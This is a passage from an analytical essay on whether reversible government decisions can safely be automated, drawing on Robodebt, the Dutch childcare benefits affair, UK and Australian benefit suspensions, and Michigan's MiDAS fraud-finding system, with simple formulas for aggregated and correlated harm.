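Later warnings had just as little effect. Peter Hanks, a senior barrister, argued at a conference in July 2017 that the scheme did not meet legal requirements. After Carney published an article on the subject in 2018, the Department of Social Services hired a law firm, Clayton Utz, which advised in a draft that August that averaging was impermissible. The department paid the bill and never asked for a final version. In early 2019 the Ombudsman drafted a section on the scheme's legality for a follow-up report, but removed it after Leon wrote that the legal position was "not uncertain". The inquiry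 found that she had no proper basis for that assurance.

### How the scheme ended

Litigation in the Federal Court finally ended the scheme, though the government at first tried to prevent a ruling. On February 4, 2019, Madeleine Masterton, a recipient, asked the court to review her debt, with help from Victoria Legal Aid. Within days the department recalculated it.

Recalculating a debt can protect the faulty method that produced it, even as it seems to give the aggrieved person what they want. Once an agency withdraws a debt, a court may have nothing left to decide, and the agency can keep using the method to raise debts against others. The inquiry found that the government had used its powers to try to stop Masterton from getting a ruling on averaging itself.

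The case still forced the department to seek legal advice that it could not easily ignore. In draft advice on March 27, 2019, government lawyers said Masterton had good prospects of winning and suggested consulting senior counsel, possibly the Solicitor-General, before deciding what to do about the whole scheme. The department took five months to request the Solicitor-General's opinion. In the meantime, on June 6, a second recipient, Deanna Amato, filed her own case. In an opinion delivered on September 24, the Solicitor-General rejected the legal basis for averaging, and in October another barrister advised that the government had no properly arguable defence against Amato.

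Stuart Robert, the minister then in charge, did not learn of the opinion until October 29. On November 19, eight weeks after the opinion arrived, he announced that the department would no longer raise debts based solely on averaged income. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful late that year, and the government closed it on June 30, 2020.

The detection lag is hard to state as a single number. Robert's announcement came about four years and five months after July 1, 2015, when the department began averaging on a large scale, and two years and eight months after Carney's ruling. The department had the information it needed from the ruling onward, so most of the delay came from its failure to act.

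### What the correction restored

In 2020 the government cancelled all debts that it had calculated wholly or partly by averaging. It refunded what people had paid and separately wrote off $1.751 billion. The correction was system-wide, since people got their money back whether or not they had complained.

A class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth*, had begun on the day of Robert's announcement. The government settled it in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start. According to BTW Media, the settlement added a fund of $112 million, which also had to cover legal costs. Divided among the 381,000 people who received refunds, the fund would come to less than $300 each before costs, though the class members were not necessarily the same people. The court approved the settlement without assessing what each person had lost.

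Refunds could not undo every loss. The mothers of two young men who had died by suicide gave evidence to the inquiry, which also knew of a third death that appeared to have resulted from a letter sent in 2017. The inquiry was confident that there had been others. Services Australia could not say how many, and the inquiry accepted that reliable figures would be hard to gather. By July 2017 Tudge knew of at least two suicides that the families had linked to the scheme. The department looked into individual cases, but these deaths did not lead it to review the scheme.

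The government had budgeted for Robodebt to save $4.772 billion. The inquiry estimated that the scheme saved $406 million and cost $971 million to run, suspend and wind back, a net loss of $565 million.

### Was the problem reversibility, or dishonesty?

A defender of the reversibility criterion could reply that Robodebt was mainly a case of officials breaking the law and hiding it. Recipients challenged their debts, the tribunal found the fault, and a law-abiding department would then have stopped the scheme. On this view, officials suppressing the results of an appeal system gives little reason to reject appeals, or to avoid relying on them where officials are honest.

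Good evidence supports this view. The new tribunal's rules provide for publishing important rulings and reporting patterns of error, and Kyrou thinks that under these rules the tribunal would likely have taken steps against the scheme by March 2017. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) confirms that officials deceived people who might have stopped the scheme.

That investigation, published in March 2026, examined six people whom the Royal Commission had referred in a confidential chapter of its report. It found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. In 2015, Mark Withnell, a manager at the Department of Human Services, intentionally misled Department of Social Services officers who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet. In 2017, Serena Wilson, a deputy head of the Department of Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman.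 The investigation found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Scott Morrison, who took the proposal to Cabinet as a minister and later became prime minister. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because their key admissions could not be used in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was insufficient. Many victims were disappointed, according to Crikey's *Cut Through podcast transcript 20 March 2026* (2026).

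The deception in 2015 matters most to the defender's argument. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that how the department assessed income would not change. If ministers had seen the legal advice, they might have dropped the plan or asked Parliament to change the law. Honesty then could have prevented all the unlawful debts. Honesty from March 2017 could still have spared people most of the scheme's duration, since large-scale averaging had by then run for only 20 of its eventual 52 or so months.

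However, several of the failures did not depend on anyone lying. Most people in the pilot failed to respond before there was any tribunal ruling to hide. Old payslips would have been just as hard to find if every official had been honest. The tribunal's first tier did not publish its rulings, for privacy and historical reasons unrelated to Robodebt, and the department had no procedure for spotting a pattern in them. An honest department with the same arrangements could also have missed what the rulings meant, though probably not for so long.

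Robodebt's illegality also made it easier to correct, because it was a single flaw that affected every averaged debt. Suppose Parliament had passed a law in 2015 that let the department average people's income whenever they did not respond. The worker with $13,000 in earnings would still have faced a demand for $2,600 if she had missed the letter, though she might have got it cancelled by finding her payslips. But Carney could not have ruled against the method, and neither Masterton nor Amato would have had much of a case. The Solicitor-General could not have advised that the debts lacked a legal basis, so the government would have had no legal reason to cancel them all at once. People would have had to contest just as many mistakes one by one.

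The inquiry similarly concluded that letting people have their own debts reviewed "could make no impression" on a failure that ran through the whole system. That is slightly too strong, because the people who won at the tribunal did benefit, and two individual court cases led to the end of the scheme. But those cases worked by forcing the government to confront a question about everyone's debts, which an ordinary appeal doesn't do.

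Robodebt doesn't show how often appeals fail in this way. It became famous because the failure was so large, whereas an agency that loses one case, finds the fault and quietly fixes the other files is unlikely to face a royal commission. Robodebt also doesn't show that a right of appeal is useless, since the rulings that were ignored existed only because people could appeal.

The case shows how little the criterion would have revealed in advance. In 2015, an official filling in a form like Canada's could have truthfully described the effects of a Robodebt letter as reversible, because the recipient could appeal all the way to a court and the department could refund any money it had taken. Both were true throughout the scheme, and both would have been true of an honest scheme as well.

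## Can a wrong decision be undone once it has taken effect?

The third premise of the argument for automating reversible decisions is that a successful challenge puts people back where they were. The Australian government refunded the Robodebt payments long after taking them, and people had to live without the money in the meantime. The Dutch childcare benefits affair is a better test of the premise, because the Dutch state has tried to repair the harm its decisions did to people's lives as well as return their money. It began paying compensation in late 2019 and hopes to finish at the end of 2027.

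### How small mistakes became large debts

In November 2020, a Dutch parliamentary committee, the Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag, questioned ministers and senior officials under oath about the childcare benefits affair. It published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), the same year.

Dutch parents who pay for childcare can get an allowance towards the cost. The tax authority pays it in advance and settles the final amount later, so parents who turn out not to have met the conditions have to pay money back. Until 2011, the authority's computer system was so poor that staff could check claims only after the authority had paid them, sometimes up to five years later.

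In 2013 the media revealed that a Bulgarian gang had used false addresses to collect other allowances, and the authority started checking many more claims before payment. A self-learning model, trained on examples of correct and incorrect claims, used a few dozen indicators to pick out doubtful claims. The Dutch data protection authority later found that this selection was discriminatory from at least March 2016 to October 2018, because one indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

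The model only chose which claims officials would check by hand, and they could ask for more evidence. Many other parents came under suspicion because of their childcare provider. When a fraud team suspected a provider, officials stopped the allowances of all the parents who used it before looking at anyone's file. Senior officials called this the "80/20" approach, on the assumption that 80 per cent of these parents were in the wrong, but they had no figures to support that. Officials treated parents in one group, labelled CAF 11, this way even after investigators had concluded that the provider had not committed fraud.

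The "all-or-nothing" rule made a failed check so damaging. The legal scholar Michiel Scheltema illustrated this with a slightly simplified version of a 2016 court case. A parent receives an allowance of €10,000 and has to add €1,300 of her own. She can prove that she paid the childcare centre the whole allowance and €1,000 of her own money, but not the last €300. The authority reclaims the entire €10,000. Because she proved €11,000 of the €11,300 in costs, a proportional rule would have reduced her allowance to about €9,735, and she would have had to repay €265.

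A missing signature or payslip could have the same effect. Parents with the lowest incomes received the largest allowances, so they generally faced the largest debts.

People made this rule, and the statute did not clearly require it. In 2009 the tax authority asked the government's lawyer whether it could cancel the whole allowance of parents who had not paid their contribution. He advised assessing each case individually and saw room for a proportional approach, though he thought the strict reading could also be defended. The authority chose the strict reading because it regarded these parents as fraudsters. Officials also had no general power to make exceptions for hardship. The cabinet had left that power out of the 2005 law on the grounds that the benefits service would have to work like a machine.

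Officials could make the debt harder to repay by deciding that it arose from "intent or gross negligence". Ordinarily, a parent could ask for a payment plan based on what she could afford. After two years the authority would stop asking her to pay the remainder, although it could still deduct it from her allowances and tax refunds for another three years. A parent found to have acted with intent or gross negligence had to repay everything in 24 equal instalments, which for a debt of €10,000 is €417 a month. If she could afford only €50 a month, she would have paid €1,200 over the two years of an ordinary plan. When parents in this category fell behind, the authority could seize their cars or force the sale of their homes, and debt counselling services could refuse to help them.

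Between 25,000 and 35,000 people received this label from 2012 to 2019. When the finance ministry later examined a sample, it judged 94 per cent of the labels unjustified by the standards of 2020, because officials had not recorded a proper reason, had not explained it to the parent, or had no clear sign of intent or gross negligence. A common reason for the label was that a parent had reported the end of childcare late. A memo from February 2016 proposed giving the label to everyone who owed more than €3,000, without any check, to get through 7,000 requests for payment plans quickly. The committee could not establish whether anyone had carried this out.

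The affair was therefore only partly automated. Software influenced whom officials suspected, but officials and judges decided what followed. The affair still tests the third premise, which is about what happens after a decision, whether a person or a machine made it.

### Why contesting the debts did not help

Veld, then head of the tax authority, testified that he had made the group approach conditional on people having the chance to get wrong decisions corrected. This condition is the reversibility criterion in practice, and the authority did not meet it. It did not explain its decisions clearly and took far too long to answer objections (the Dutch form of internal review). The review was also not independent of the official who had made the first decision.

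Parents who went to court often lost as well. Until October 2019, the highest court for these cases, a division of the Council of State, held that the law required the authority to reclaim the full amount. It also held that neither officials nor judges could reduce a debt for being out of proportion to the mistake. The court made small exceptions, such as for rounding differences. The law professor S.E. Zijlstra, who analysed the rulings for the committee, concluded that the court had in effect not reviewed proportionality at all.

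The authority and the court reinforced each other's position. The authority had asked the judges to confirm its strict reading of the law, and once they did, officials believed they had no choice. In 2012 the responsible minister, Frans Weekers, wanted to collect only the missing contributions from one group of parents. Then the Council of State upheld a demand for full repayment in another case, his officials advised him that the law left no alternative, and he gave in.

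Dutch parents could do everything that supporters of the reversibility criterion expect of them and still lose, because the judges applied the same bad rule as the officials. The failure was different in Robodebt, where a tribunal usually rejected the faulty method but the department kept using it.

Zijlstra found that legal scholars wrote nothing about this line of rulings until 2018, and that only two did so before the court reversed its position. On October 23, 2019, in a case about a debt of €34,566, the court held that the law let the authority reduce what it reclaimed, although the law's wording had not changed. The judges said that the many cases before them had shown how serious the financial consequences were, and they also cited reports by the national ombudsman and a government advisory council.

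In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the benefits service, recommended compensating the CAF 11 parents, but the managers did not follow her advice. The ombudsman also recommended compensation that August. The government at first offered apologies to parents who turned out to have been entitled to the allowance. It told them to apply for damages individually, although officials had stopped the whole group's payments at once. Forced collection in similar cases went on until November 2019.

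A second parliamentary inquiry looked at Dutch fraud policy more broadly and published *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and the Law") in February 2024. On receiving the report, the speaker of the lower house summarised its conclusions (Tweede Kamer, 2024): the state had violated fundamental rights, the checks and balances had not worked, and people who fought back had practically no chance from the start. The inquiry also warned that another such scandal could happen tomorrow. Stultiens (2024) reminded the government of this warning when asking why reform was taking so long, in *Vragen van het lid Stultiens (GroenLinks-PvdA) aan de Minister-President en de Minister*.

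### What it has taken to put things right

Nextens reported that in December 2020 the government promised every affected parent €30,000 within four months and said that those with larger losses could claim more. Nearly six years later, many of those larger claims are still open.

By October 2024 more than 69,000 parents had applied for recognition as victims, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2024), a letter from the minister in charge. The authorities have recognised roughly 40,000. In March 2026 the government expected the whole operation to cost no more than €11.6 billion, according to the Eerste Kamer (2026), the upper house of parliament. That is about €168,000 for every parent who applied. The total includes administration and help for children and former partners, so this average is not what a typical parent receives. But it is several times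 the €34,566 debt, itself a large one, in the case that ended the all-or-nothing rule. Repairing the damage has cost far more than collecting the right amount at the start would have.

In this operation, the authorities first check whether a parent qualifies and then assess her case in full. By early 2026 they had finished nearly all the full assessments and the applications for help with debts, according to 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026). Most of the remaining work concerns "additional damage", meaning losses beyond the standard compensation.

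Parents can claim for additional damage through a government website or through a foundation, SGH, which listens to their story and works out a sum from it. The website can produce an offer within a month and SGH takes about three times as long, but four out of five parents choose SGH, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). Some have to wait 180 days before SGH even starts on their claim, according to Moinat (2026), in *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen*, a set of parliamentary questions based on a newspaper report. (The preference for SGH suggests that many parents want someone to hear what happened to them, as some of the welfare recipients who appealed in New York did.)

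SGH was settling about 300 claims a month in September 2026. Palmen, the former legal adviser who is now the minister responsible for the recovery, says it needs to settle at least 675 a month to meet the target for the end of 2027. That is about 10,100 claims over the 15 months from October 2026. At 300 a month, SGH would settle 4,500 by the deadline and need almost 19 more months for the rest, so the last parents would get an offer in the middle of 2029. Palmen has set up a taskforce to prevent this.

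People can also contest the decisions made during the recovery. NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* mentions thousands of pending objections. After waiting years for someone to review her debt, a parent may now be waiting for a review of her compensation too.

Compensation is hard to make both fast and accurate. Suppose three parents lost €5,000, €30,000 and €150,000. A flat payment of €30,000 can go out quickly because nobody has to prove anything, but it gives the first parent six times her loss and leaves the third €120,000 short. Individual assessment would be fairer, but the third parent would have to document years of losses and wait for somebody to check them. The Dutch government has combined the two methods and has faced complaints about delays as well as press reports of possible overcompensation. The minister addressed those reports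 in July 2026 in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026).

### Homes, debts and children

The state can return a payment it should not have taken, but it is much harder to undo what parents did to make that payment. In his written statement to the committee, *Schriftelijke verklaring van J.J.M. Uijlenbroek* (Uijlenbroek, 2020), the former head of the tax authority acknowledged that the debts had pushed families into poverty and strained relationships.

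Suppose a parent sells a car worth €3,000 for €2,000 because she needs money this week to pay the authority a debt she doesn't owe. If the authority later refunds the €2,000, its books balance, but she has still lost €1,000 and the use of the car. If she also has to give up a job she could reach only by car, her loss is larger and harder to prove. An official who assesses her claim eight years later has to decide whether she would have kept the job if she had kept the car.

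The original debt can also lead to debts to other people. A family that pays the tax authority first may fall behind with the landlord and the energy company, which then add their own charges. Cancelling the original debt doesn't cancel these, so the Dutch recovery needed a separate scheme for them. Municipalities also offer parents help with housing, work, family life and health, in recognition that a refund is not enough. But this help can't give a family back their old home or the years someone spent ill.

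The most serious harm people associate with the affair is the removal of children from their families. According to Statistics Netherlands, more than 1,600 children of recognised victims went into care between 2015 and 2021. Many people took figures like this to mean that the debts the tax authority imposed had caused the removals.

The official statistics do not support that conclusion for the group as a whole. In 2022 the office compared affected families with similar families that the affair had not touched, and found that becoming a victim did not measurably raise the chance of a child protection measure. Children in both groups were more likely than the average Dutch child to be under such a measure. The affair mostly hit parents with low incomes, many of them single, and those families have more contact with child protection anyway.

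A comparison of averages can't rule out that debt was the deciding factor in some families. The comparison group may also have included some parents whom nobody had yet recognised as victims, which would make the two groups look more alike than they were. So the 1,600 is not a count of children taken into care because of the affair, and the true number is unknown. For any child who was, the removal is only partly reversible, because a court can send the child home but can't restore the years spent away from the family.

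Courts are still working out what the state owes the children, some of whom were small when the debts began and are now adults. *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag en de uitspraak van de* (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026) reports that the district court in The Hague has held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. The court's ruling was published on November 25, 2026, and Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, who are members of parliament, submitted questions about it on December 3.

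### When a payment stops for a few weeks

The Dutch debts were large and lasted for years, so a defender of the criterion could say that nobody should have called them low-stakes. A payment that stops by mistake and resumes a few weeks later, as in two cases from 2025, is a fairer test.

Australian jobseekers can lose their benefit if they repeatedly fail to meet conditions such as attending appointments. Parliament changed the law in 2022 so that the decision-maker had to consider a person's circumstances before cancelling a payment, but the software kept cancelling payments without that step. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that this had happened to 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024. The responsible department had known about the problem for around ten months before it stopped the cancellations.

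The fault was that no official considered the circumstances of the 964 people. Some might have lost their benefit anyway, so it is hard to say how many of the outcomes were wrong. The penalty was severe for people with little money, because a cancellation for repeated failures normally means a four-week wait before payments can restart.

In Britain the sums were smaller, but many more people were affected. The tax authority, HMRC, used border records to look for parents who had moved abroad but still claimed child benefit. If the records showed a family leaving the country but not coming back, HMRC suspended the payment and asked the parent to prove that she still lived in the UK. The records were incomplete. Families in Northern Ireland, for example, often fly home through Dublin and cross a land border where nobody records their return. HMRC suspended payments to about 23,500 families,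 most of whom turned out to be still entitled. It apologised after press reports in the autumn of 2025.

Child benefit for one child was then £26.05 a week. If a suspension lasted eight weeks, the parent went without £208.40 and got it back afterwards. For many of these families, this was probably the kind of decision that an agency could safely automate and correct later.

The harm from an interrupted payment depends on how long the household can manage without it. A household can manage for *B* ÷ *E* weeks, where *B* is the savings it can draw on and *E* is the weekly spending it can't postpone or cover from its remaining income. If the payment resumes within that time, the household refills its savings and loses little beyond some sleep and some hours on the phone. If it takes longer, the household has to find money somewhere else.

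Two hypothetical jobseekers each receive $400 a week, have no other income, and need $380 a week for rent and food. One has $3,000 in savings, enough for almost eight weeks, while the other has $300, which won't cover one week. An agency wrongly cancels both payments, restores them after four weeks, and pays each jobseeker the missing $1,600. This puts the first jobseeker back where she was, but the second has already had to find $1,220 elsewhere. If she borrowed it at a total cost of 24 per cent, she is $293 worse off even after the repayment, and if nobody would lend her the money, she has missed her rent.

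The agency made the same mistake in both cases and corrected it equally fast, but only one of the jobseekers fully recovered. An official who classifies the decision as reversible is assuming that a jobseeker she has never met has enough savings to last until a mistake is corrected.

These examples suggest that an agency can repay a sum of money, but can't give back the time a person spent without it or undo what she did to cope. A small sum limits the harm only if that time was also short and she had to do little to cope. A cancelled payment of £26 is minor for most households, but it can cause a bounced direct debit and a bank charge in a household that had budgeted to the last pound.

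### How much can quick repayment with compensation achieve?

Most people would not notice a week's delay in receiving £26, and not every interruption is comparable to the Dutch affair, even on a small scale. If an agency corrects an error within days, adds interest and covers any bank charges, the remaining harm will often be trivial. The café worker who pays a wrong debt of $400 and gets it back two months later loses about $3 in interest at 5 per cent a year. A standard $50 payment for her trouble would leave her financially better off, unless she went short in the meantime.

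The evidence supports this reply best where the operator knows whom it has wronged and doesn't make them prove much. HMRC had a list of every family whose payment it had suspended, so it could go back through the cases once it accepted that the data were unreliable. Even the Dutch government, which took years to decide to compensate the CAF 11 parents, paid them quickly once it had decided. An advisory committee recommended compensation in mid-November 2019, and by December 24 the government had paid 280 of the 287 parents.

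The cost of compensating that group was not the obstacle. *Ongekend onrecht* attributes the delay partly to legal risks and to fear of setting a precedent for other parents. Australian officials similarly worried about what one tribunal ruling would mean for everyone else's debts. So an agency that can correct a mistake in weeks may still take years, and an official who assumes a quick reversal when deciding what to automate is relying on the agency to make a later decision that it may have reasons to put off.

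Compensation also works less well the longer the mistake lasts. After a month, a parent can produce a bank statement showing a late fee, but after eight years she may have to show that she would otherwise have kept a house, a job or a marriage, and no evidence can settle that with much confidence. The state must then either pay her on weak evidence or turn her away for lack of proof.

Quick repayment works worst for people who can't manage for even a few weeks without the money. An agency that automates decisions about means-tested benefits should expect many such claimants, because these benefits go to people with low incomes, and sometimes only to those with few savings.

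## How does harm add up across many small decisions?

The fourth premise of the case for automating reversible decisions is that any uncorrected harm is small because the stakes of each decision are small. An agency that wrongly takes $1,000 from one household has made a modest mistake, but the total harm depends on how many households it does this to and how long it takes to discover the error.

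### Two formulas

Let *N* be the number of decisions, *e* the error rate, *h* the harm per error, *c* the chance that someone contests a wrong decision, and *s* the chance that the challenge succeeds. Then:

Uncorrected harm = *N* × *e* × *h* × (1 − *c* × *s*)

(Here *c* covers both noticing a mistake and acting on it, which the earlier formula for appeals kept apart.)

Suppose an agency makes 400,000 decisions and gets 20 per cent of them wrong, and each error costs the person affected $1,000. People contest 5 per cent of the wrong decisions, and 80 per cent of those challenges succeed. Appeals therefore correct 3,200 of the 80,000 errors. The other 76,800 cost people a total of $76.8 million.

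Halving the error rate would halve that figure, to $38.4 million. To achieve the same reduction through appeals alone, the agency would have to get people to contest 65 per cent of wrong decisions, up from 5 per cent.

The formula leaves out harm to people whose challenges succeed, so it understates the total. Suppose each of them still loses $150 in time, borrowing and bank charges before the decision is reversed. If *d* is this loss, the extra term is *N* × *e* × *c* × *s* × *d*. With 3,200 successful challenges, it adds only $480,000. But if the agency reversed all 80,000 errors, $12 million of harm would remain.

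A second formula describes the harm that builds up before the operator stops a faulty system. If *W* is the number of decisions per week and *T* is the detection lag in weeks:

Harm before the system stops = *W* × *e* × *h* × *T*

At 4,000 decisions a week, the same agency causes $800,000 of harm a week and reaches its 400,000 decisions after 100 weeks. Successful appeals over that period recovered a total of $3.2 million, which equals the harm the agency would have prevented by stopping the software four weeks sooner.

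The same lag does much less damage when the work is slow. Suppose a clerk who has misread a rule decides 20 files a week and gets one in five wrong. If the first correction from an appeal reaches her after ten weeks, she will have made 40 wrong decisions. A program with the same error rate that decides 4,000 files a week would have made 8,000.

### Errors with one cause

Neither formula has a term for correlated errors. Correlation doesn't change the average total harm, but it strongly affects whether that harm is spread out or comes in clusters.

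Suppose 400 clerks each decide 1,000 files a year, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of misreading the income rule in a way that spoils a fifth of her files. About 20 clerks will misread it, and in nearly every year the office will make between 2,000 and 6,000 errors. If one program with the same 5 per cent chance of containing the misreading replaces the clerks, the expected number of errors is still 4,000. But the program has a 95 per cent chance of making none and a 5 per cent chance of making 80,000, far more than a review office staffed for 4,000 could handle.

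Even 80,000 identical errors are hard to spot when people appeal separately, because each reviewer sees one case at a time. In the first example, the 800 wrong decisions in a typical week lead to 40 challenges and 32 reversals. If 40 reviewers share the work, each one sees about one of these challenges a week, among unrelated cases. She finds the right payslip, corrects the figure and closes the file, and it looks to her like an ordinary mistake. Somebody who sorted all 32 reversals by cause would probably see the pattern within a week or two, but that is a different job, and nobody had it at the department that ran Robodebt, which went on to refund about 381,000 people.

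Criminal courts can miss a shared cause too. British courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud over twenty years because of flawed software, as *When is automated decision making legitimate?* recounts. Each trial concerned one defendant and one post office's accounts.

### When many institutions use the same algorithm

An algorithm can also spread an error across organisations. *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2021), by the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, distinguishes two ways a decision can be arbitrary. It may be inconsistent, giving different answers to two people with the same facts, or it may follow a rule that has no good reason behind it. Software with fixed rules largely fixes the first problem but can make the second worse. The textbook chapter gives the example of a coach who consistently picks runners by the colour of their shoes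 and whose team still loses.

If this coach rejects a runner, the runner can try another club. Creel and Hellman argue that the serious wrong comes with scale, when the same baseless rule governs a whole field and shuts the same people out everywhere. A baseless rule at a government agency has this effect from the start, because nobody can take an unemployment claim to another agency.

Suppose five lenders each wrongly reject 10 per cent of good applicants, and their mistakes are unrelated. A good applicant who tries all five has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being refused by all of them. If all five lenders adopt one model that wrongly rejects only 5 per cent, her chance is 1 in 20. Real lenders look at the same credit files, so their mistakes already overlap and the real difference is smaller. The argument that a refused loan has no lasting effect holds only if the next lender might decide differently.

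Institutions can also lose out. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modelled firms that hire in turn from one pool of candidates. Each firm can use a shared algorithm or its own, less accurate judgment. They proved that every firm can be better off choosing the algorithm, even though the firms would together hire better people if they all used their own judgment. This is because a second firm that judges for itself brings a fresh opinion to the remaining candidates, while one that uses the shared ranking takes the next name on the list. The proof shows that this can happen under certain conditions, but not how common those conditions are.

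### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Governments rarely recheck decisions that nobody contested. Michigan did so for tens of thousands of unemployment fraud accusations, so its records contain an error rate for uncontested cases, which appeal statistics lack.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 federal district court opinion in a suit by five claimants, describes how it worked and calls it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". When MiDAS found a conflict between an employer's records and what a claimant had told the agency, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. If she did not reply within 10 days online, or 14 days on paper, the software recorded that she had intentionally deceived the agency. If she did reply, certain multiple-choice answers led to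 the same finding, even when she also stated that she had not meant to give false information. The program could not judge intent, which is what separates fraud from a mistake.

The software then issued a demand for repayment, plus a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. The claimant had 30 days to appeal. After that, the agency could take her tax refunds and then part of her wages.

Some of the conflicts did not exist. Like Robodebt, MiDAS averaged people's earnings, in its case over a quarter. Suppose a worker earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses her job, and collects $300 a week in benefits for the other eight weeks, truthfully reporting no income. The software counts her as earning $500 in each of the 13 weeks. If that much income would have disqualified her, it treats all $2,400 she collected as an overpayment. A fourfold penalty adds $9,600, so she owes $12,000.

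One of the five claimants, Patti Jo Cahoo, received a demand for $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties. She had not answered a questionnaire that the agency posted to her online account nearly a year after her benefits ended. She admitted deleting the agency's emails and not reading its letters, as people often do when they think their dealings with an agency are over.

### How often was MiDAS wrong?

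Published error rates for fraud findings by MiDAS, the Michigan unemployment agency's computer system, range from 44 to 93 per cent, mostly because they cover different groups of cases. The first figures came in September 2015, after the agency had withdrawn 8,500 disputed cases from the queue for a judge so that its own staff could review them. FOX 17 (2015), a local television station, reported that staff had upheld 582 of the first 7,328. The Michigan Auditor General's audit, *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS)* (2016), examined fraud findings that had gone to judges. The judges had upheld 8 per cent, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016).

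The agency then began reviewing cases that MiDAS had decided without staff. By December 2016 it had reviewed 22,427 and overturned 93 per cent (FOX 17, 2016). Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the system had flagged 53,633 cases for fraud. The agency next reviewed cases in which staff had played some part. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives interim results, and *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives the final count from August of that year.

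| Date of figures | Cases | Share not upheld |
|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | 7,328 cases withdrawn from the judges' queue | 92% |
| February 2016 | Fraud findings that went before a judge | 92%, including dismissals and cases sent back |
| December 2016 | 22,427 fully automated findings | 93% |
| May 2017 | 14,454 findings with some staff involvement | 47.5% |
| August 2017 | 40,195 fully automated findings that nobody appealed | 85% |
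| August 2017 | 22,589 findings that software started and an investigator handled, also unappealed | 44% |

The August 2017 figures are the best guide because they cover the whole period and come from a completed review. The better-known 93 per cent came from the agency's own review, though people sometimes credit it to another body. The court's 2018 opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, which repeats the claimants' allegations, attributes it to the Auditor General. If those 22,427 cases are among the 40,195, as seems likely, the agency overturned about 75 per cent of the rest.

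A reversal did not always mean that the claimant owed nothing. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended fraud. If so, the accusation and the penalty were wrong, but the debt may have been right. The agency had an interest in giving this account, but it is also what one would expect from a program that could detect an overpayment and could not assess intent. Bridge Michigan, a news site, goes further than the agency and describes some 40,000 people with valid claims.

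The 85 and 44 per cent error rates are hard to compare because investigators may have received the cases with stronger evidence of fraud, so the gap doesn't prove that human involvement halves the error rate. The two groups are also hard to separate. Staff applied the same decision rules as the software. An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings against Kristen Mendyk, another of the claimants, but the computer's log marked the steps as automatic, and they had taken place within seconds of each other between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

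Staff involvement did not make the errors independent either. Quarterly averaging was the reason for 72 per cent of the reversals the agency had reported by May 2017, or about 4,950 cases. The agency now overturned findings based on averaging unless the employer supplied a week-by-week breakdown. Employers often failed to do so, so a few of the people it cleared may have been working while they claimed.

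### Why appeals did not contain the damage

The law allowed claimants to ask the agency to reconsider, go to an administrative judge, request a rehearing, appeal to a commission and then go to a state court. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (2023), a federal appeals court relied on these options when it held that two of the agency's managers were immune from the suit. The four remaining claimants had lost no money until months or years after their notices, and could have used every stage of appeal before then. The court did not decide whether the notices themselves met constitutional standards.

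In practice, appeals resolved 4,955 cases and 62,784 went unappealed, a contest rate of about 7 per cent, close to the 5 per cent in the invented example. The agency reviewed the unappealed cases and reversed 43,928 of them, according to MIRS News Service. Even if all 4,955 appeals succeeded, they corrected only about a tenth of the findings that the state eventually overturned. It is unclear whether the agency's totals include the 8,500 cases withdrawn from the judges. If they don't, the share could be higher, but still less than a quarter.

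The people who did appeal overwhelmed the judges, whose backlog passed 26,000 cases in April 2015. Judges were rejecting nine in ten of the fraud findings that reached them. That rate should have been a strong warning, but each ruling settled only one claim. The claimants' complaint alleges that officials took some judges off fraud cases after those judges raised concerns about how many findings were invalid.

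A second opinion in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, from 2021, describes what managers knew. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the policy unit, testified that he had advised against the rules for finding fraud and that nobody acted on his advice. It is unclear when he gave it or to which director. The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after staff told the director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, that the system was finding fraud too often. The warning that led to this change came from people who could see many cases at once. The next month, the US Department of Labor objected that software was not allowed to decide such cases, but Moffet-Massey still replied that the regulations contained no such limit.

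The system ran for about 22 months. If the 43,928 fraud findings that the agency later withdrew were spread evenly over that time, each month of delay added about 2,000 of them. After the shutdown, the agency needed two more years to review the files.

The agency set aside $20.8 million for refunds, or about $470 for each reversed finding. The average is low because in many cases the agency had not yet collected anything; in the interim review, it owed a refund in only 13 per cent of reversals. But a debt can harm people even if they haven't paid it. Three of the five claimants in the federal suit had filed for bankruptcy, though the fraud findings may not have been the only reason. Democrats in the state legislature pointed out that the refunds also left out late fees and court costs.

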